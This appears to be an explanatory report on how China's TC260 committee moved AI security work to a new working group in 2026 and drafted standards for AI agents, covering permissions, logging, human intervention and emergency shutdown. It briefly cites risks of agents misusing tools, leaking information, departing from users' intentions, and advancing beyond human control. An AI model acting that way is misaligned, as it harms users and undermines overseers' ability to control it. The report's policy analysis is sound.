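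## How AI moved to a separate group in 2026: the standards for AI agents

On 20 March 2026 TC260 announced that it was forming WG9, a working group for AI security, and called for members. It formally established the group at its spring Standards Week in Zhuhai, which opened on 31 March, and WG9 held its first meeting there. SWG-ETS also met in Zhuhai, but many of its AI projects had moved to WG9. These included the work on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions.

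### The new group

According to Digital Policy Alert, WG9's tasks are to survey AI security standards and where they are heading, propose a system for them, and research and write them. Proposing a system partly repeats work TC260 had already done, since the five-part plan of January 2025 was such a system. WG9 still discussed the framework again at its first meeting.

The chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. SESEC counted 89 member organisations at the launch. It gave five foreign-invested members as examples, the Chinese arms of Siemens, Microsoft, Dell, Fujifilm and Amazon Web Services, so there may be more. SWG-ETS had 145 members a year earlier, if that figure is right. WG9 started smaller and held an open call, so organisations probably applied afresh, with about two weeks to do so, rather than being transferred by TC260.

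Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended WG9's second full meeting, in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, and discussed 16 proposed national standards. Some of those organisations may have been guests, so this isn't a membership figure. The third full meeting was on 18 July at Zhou's laboratory, according to Sina. WG9 held three full meetings in under four months, while TC260 as a whole holds two Standards Weeks a year.

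At least three projects on WG9's agenda in Zhuhai came from the SWG-ETS programme of September 2025. They deal with grading the security of AI applications, with AI and minors, and with services that write code.

No public source seems to give TC260's reason for the split, so any explanation is inference. SESEC's account and Digital Policy Alert's summary of the call for members describe WG9's tasks, and Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026) reports the group's formation and mandate, but none explains why WG9 needed to be separate from SWG-ETS.

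The most likely reason for the move is workload. SWG-ETS had reported a programme of 38 AI documents, most of them unfinished, and CAC would soon need more. Two mandatory standards came up at WG9's first meeting, one on agents and the other on "anthropomorphic" AI services, which interact with users as a person would. CAC had released draft rules for those services in December 2025, and TC260 was to develop the standard in parallel. CAC issued the final rules in April 2026, so the drafters now have to revise their text to match. WG9's leaders expect approval for publication in April 2027. SWG-ETS could perhaps have managed such a project, but a group that works only on AI can meet more often and recruit more specialists. There was also a precedent, since big data had already moved to WG8.

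### From a planned guide to a mandatory standard

The September 2025 programme included plans for a practice guide on security requirements for agents and a project on interoperability, meaning how agents work with one another safely. SESEC's April 2026 list contains no official project on agents.

By then, however, CAC had proposed a mandatory national standard, "Basic Requirements for the Security of Intelligent Agent Applications". SAC approved the project that summer, according to *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026), a telecoms newspaper article republished by the Xinhua news agency. The article calls the standard the world's first mandatory national one on agent security. CAC is formally in charge, and CESI, CNCERT and the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile lead the drafting. CESI and CNCERT were also the first two names on both versions of the generative AI requirements, so the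 main drafting institutions changed less than the working groups did.

SESEC describes a standard that covers an agent's whole life, from design to maintenance, and applies to manufacturers, developers and operators. It would regulate:

- how an agent identifies itself;
- how it uses system permissions and calls on tools;
- what data it collects and how it uses them;
- when a human must intervene in a high-risk operation;
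- how the provider protects inputs and outputs, keeps logs and monitors the agent;
- how the provider blocks abnormal behaviour and shuts the agent down in an emergency.

According to SESEC's spring account, the standard applies to agents that run in the cloud or on devices such as phones, computers and wearables, if they can use system or local tools to carry out operations. The July article describes the standard as focused on products and services for the public, so an agent that a company builds only for its own staff may fall outside it, although SESEC mentions no such limit.

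SESEC lists a draft on WG9's agenda called "General Security Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Agent Application", which is probably the mandatory standard under a different translation. It also lists a new proposal for a "Basic Specification for Agent Security". SESEC does not describe the proposal's content, but it may be a separate standard, and it may have developed from the practice guide planned in 2025.

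### Data, and agents that talk to each other

WG8, the data security group, considered its own proposal on agents in Zhuhai. It concerns what happens to data while an agent works, from collection to deletion, and would apply to the organisations that design, build, deploy and run agents. SESEC describes four main ideas:

- **Checks while the agent runs.** When an agent retrieves data, calls a tool or writes to its long-term memory, the system checks that the action is authorised and uses no more data than necessary.
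- **Narrow access.** The agent can reach only what is on an approved list, and it passes on only the context that a task needs, not the whole history of a session.
- **Rules that follow the data.** A summary, a tag or a numerical representation of some data is subject to the same requirements as the original, including when the agent stores it in memory.
- **Human control in sensitive settings.** Critical infrastructure, state bodies and automated high-risk operations need stricter controls, with double verification by humans where necessary.

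A second WG8 proposal covers the personal information of people who use AI systems such as agents. It would give them a privacy mode that keeps their data out of the cloud, training and long-term storage, and would let them refuse, within four clicks, to have their data used for training.

On 29 July, around the time SAC approved the mandatory standard, TC260 published another draft for comment. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) says the draft recommends safeguards for agents that interact with one another or with external tools. The risks include false identities, unauthorised access and "cascading hallucinations", in which one agent's false output misleads the next. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation* (2026) identifies the draft as a practice guide. The public had two weeks to comment,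 compared with 60 days for the generative AI standard.

This guide looks like the successor to the interoperability project in the SWG-ETS programme, though the titles don't match closely enough to be sure. If it is, TC260's plans for its two 2025 subjects have changed in opposite directions. Agent security is now the subject of a mandatory standard instead of the voluntary guide TC260 had planned, while interoperability has a draft guide where TC260 had apparently planned a standard.

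In June, Li (2026) reported in *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* that China also has seven national standards on how agents identify themselves, find one another, collaborate and use external tools. Li does not name the committee responsible in the summary. The general AI committee, TC28/SC42, is a plausible candidate because it deals with how AI systems work together, whereas TC260's guide covers how they can do so securely.

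TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. *2026年国家网络安全宣传周开幕* (王 and 萧, 2026) reports its release in Jinan on 14 September. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI is moving from answering questions to performing tasks, that models show signs of improving themselves, and that people should watch whether the technology advances beyond their ability to predict and control it. The national standard on generative AI had dropped a related warning about systems that copy or modify themselves. The Framework gives the subject more prominence but is not a standard.

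| TC260 document on agents | Group | Form | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic requirements for agent applications | WG9 | Mandatory standard | Project approved, July 2026 |
| Basic specification for agent security | WG9 | Proposed standard | Proposal, spring 2026 |
| Data processing by agents | WG8 | Proposed standard | Proposal, spring 2026 |
| Personal information of AI users | WG8 | Proposed standard | Proposal, spring 2026 |
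| Interaction between agents | Not stated | Practice guide | Comments closed, 12 August 2026 |
| Technical report on agents | Not stated | Technical report | Released, 31 March 2026 |
| Framework 3.0, appendix on agents | Not stated | Guidance | Published, September 2026 |

The documents overlap most where an agent uses a tool. Suppose someone asks an agent on their phone to book a trip. The agent reads the person's calendar, calls an airline's booking tool and negotiates with a hotel's agent. Under the mandatory standard, the provider would need to control the agent's access to the calendar, log its actions and be able to stop it. The WG8 proposal would limit which calendar entries the agent could pass to the airline, and would also apply to any summary of the entries that the agent kept. The practice guide would deal with whether the hotel's agent was genuine. But the mandatory standard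 also covers data and identity, and it and the WG8 proposal both call for human intervention in high-risk operations. If the two groups define "high-risk" differently, a company could have to satisfy both definitions. TC260's experts complained about overlapping responsibilities in 2025, and giving AI its own group does not remove this overlap.

### Whether binding rules come too early

The plan for a mandatory standard was controversial in Zhuhai. SESEC reports objections that the definition of an agent was unclear, that the technology was immature, and that binding rules at this stage could hinder innovation.

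The first question has been partly answered. In May, CAC, the state planning commission and the industry ministry jointly published a policy document on agents, which defines them as intelligent systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. 法治日报's *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026), an opinion piece by Zhao Jingwu, quotes this definition. It sets no threshold for any of the five abilities, so it is debatable whether simple products count, such as a voice assistant that follows fixed commands. SESEC's description of the standard has a more practical test, which is whether the application can use tools to carry out operations.

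The second objection still had support eight months later. Zhao wrote in December that the industry's technical approaches, business models and division of labour had not settled. But Zhao does not conclude that regulators should wait, and argues that a failure becomes more likely to spread through the whole industry as agents become more widely used. An agent can also search for vulnerabilities and write phishing emails without getting tired, while defenders still depend on people.

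The article on the standard's approval comes closest to a reply from the drafters' side. According to 宜, a binding standard is timely because the risks have moved from what AI systems say to what they do, including leaking information, misusing tools and departing from the user's intentions. The article also says the standard leaves reasonable room for innovation, but does not explain how. It praises China Mobile's technical capabilities at some length, so it is not an independent assessment.

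How soon the standard becomes outdated depends largely on how detailed the final text is. A duty to keep logs or provide an emergency stop would still make sense if developers changed how they build agents, but a precise rule about permissions on today's phones might not. According to the same article, the standard is meant to turn broad safety limits into requirements that a laboratory can test, which suggests a more detailed text and so a greater risk of becoming outdated. Companies have some time to prepare. The mandatory standard was not among the seven drafts that TC260 put out for comment in late August, according to USITO. The generative AI standard took 17 months from public draft to entry into force. At a similar pace, an agent standard published in draft at the end of 2026 would not take effect before 2028.

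The standard may matter to companies before then. Zhao cites a new national plan for digital development that calls for better assessment and filing of agents. If CAC asks providers to file their agents as they already file generative AI services, it will need assessment criteria, and the draft standard would be an obvious source.

### What is left for SWG-ETS

SWG-ETS was one of nine groups that met in Zhuhai, and SESEC still listed its field as emerging technologies. The group's discussions are not public. SESEC published agendas only for the sessions it attended: the plenary and the meetings of WG5, WG7, WG8 and WG9.

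Apart from AI, the group's original remit covers quantum computing, blockchain, cloud computing and almost any other new technology. In Zhuhai, TC260 also held a technical session on the cybersecurity of low-altitude equipment, such as drones, and its April 2026 list includes a mandatory standard on data links for civil drones. Both subjects would suit SWG-ETS, but SESEC does not link either to a working group.

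The five technical reports that TC260's secretariat released at the plenary session may be the best clue to SWG-ETS's recent work. They cover AI agents, smart driving, industrial embodied AI, 6G and satellite communication networks. SESEC does not say who prepared them. WG9 probably did not, since TC260 was only just setting it up. SWG-ETS is more likely, because its programme six months earlier had projects on agents, intelligent driving and embodied AI, and its remit is broad enough to include 6G and satellite networks. The secretariat may equally have commissioned the reports itself, or asked WG6 to prepare the two on networks.

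Public accounts of TC260's work since Zhuhai don't mention SWG-ETS. Only one of the seven drafts released in August, on desktop cloud security, clearly falls within the group's remit, and USITO does not say which group was responsible for it. SWG-ETS may still be active but go unmentioned because most of the coverage is about AI, which would now concern WG9. If the group did prepare the technical reports, it may be turning into a place where TC260 studies a technology before deciding whether to write standards for it. It could instead disappear from the list of groups without an announcement, as the big data group did.
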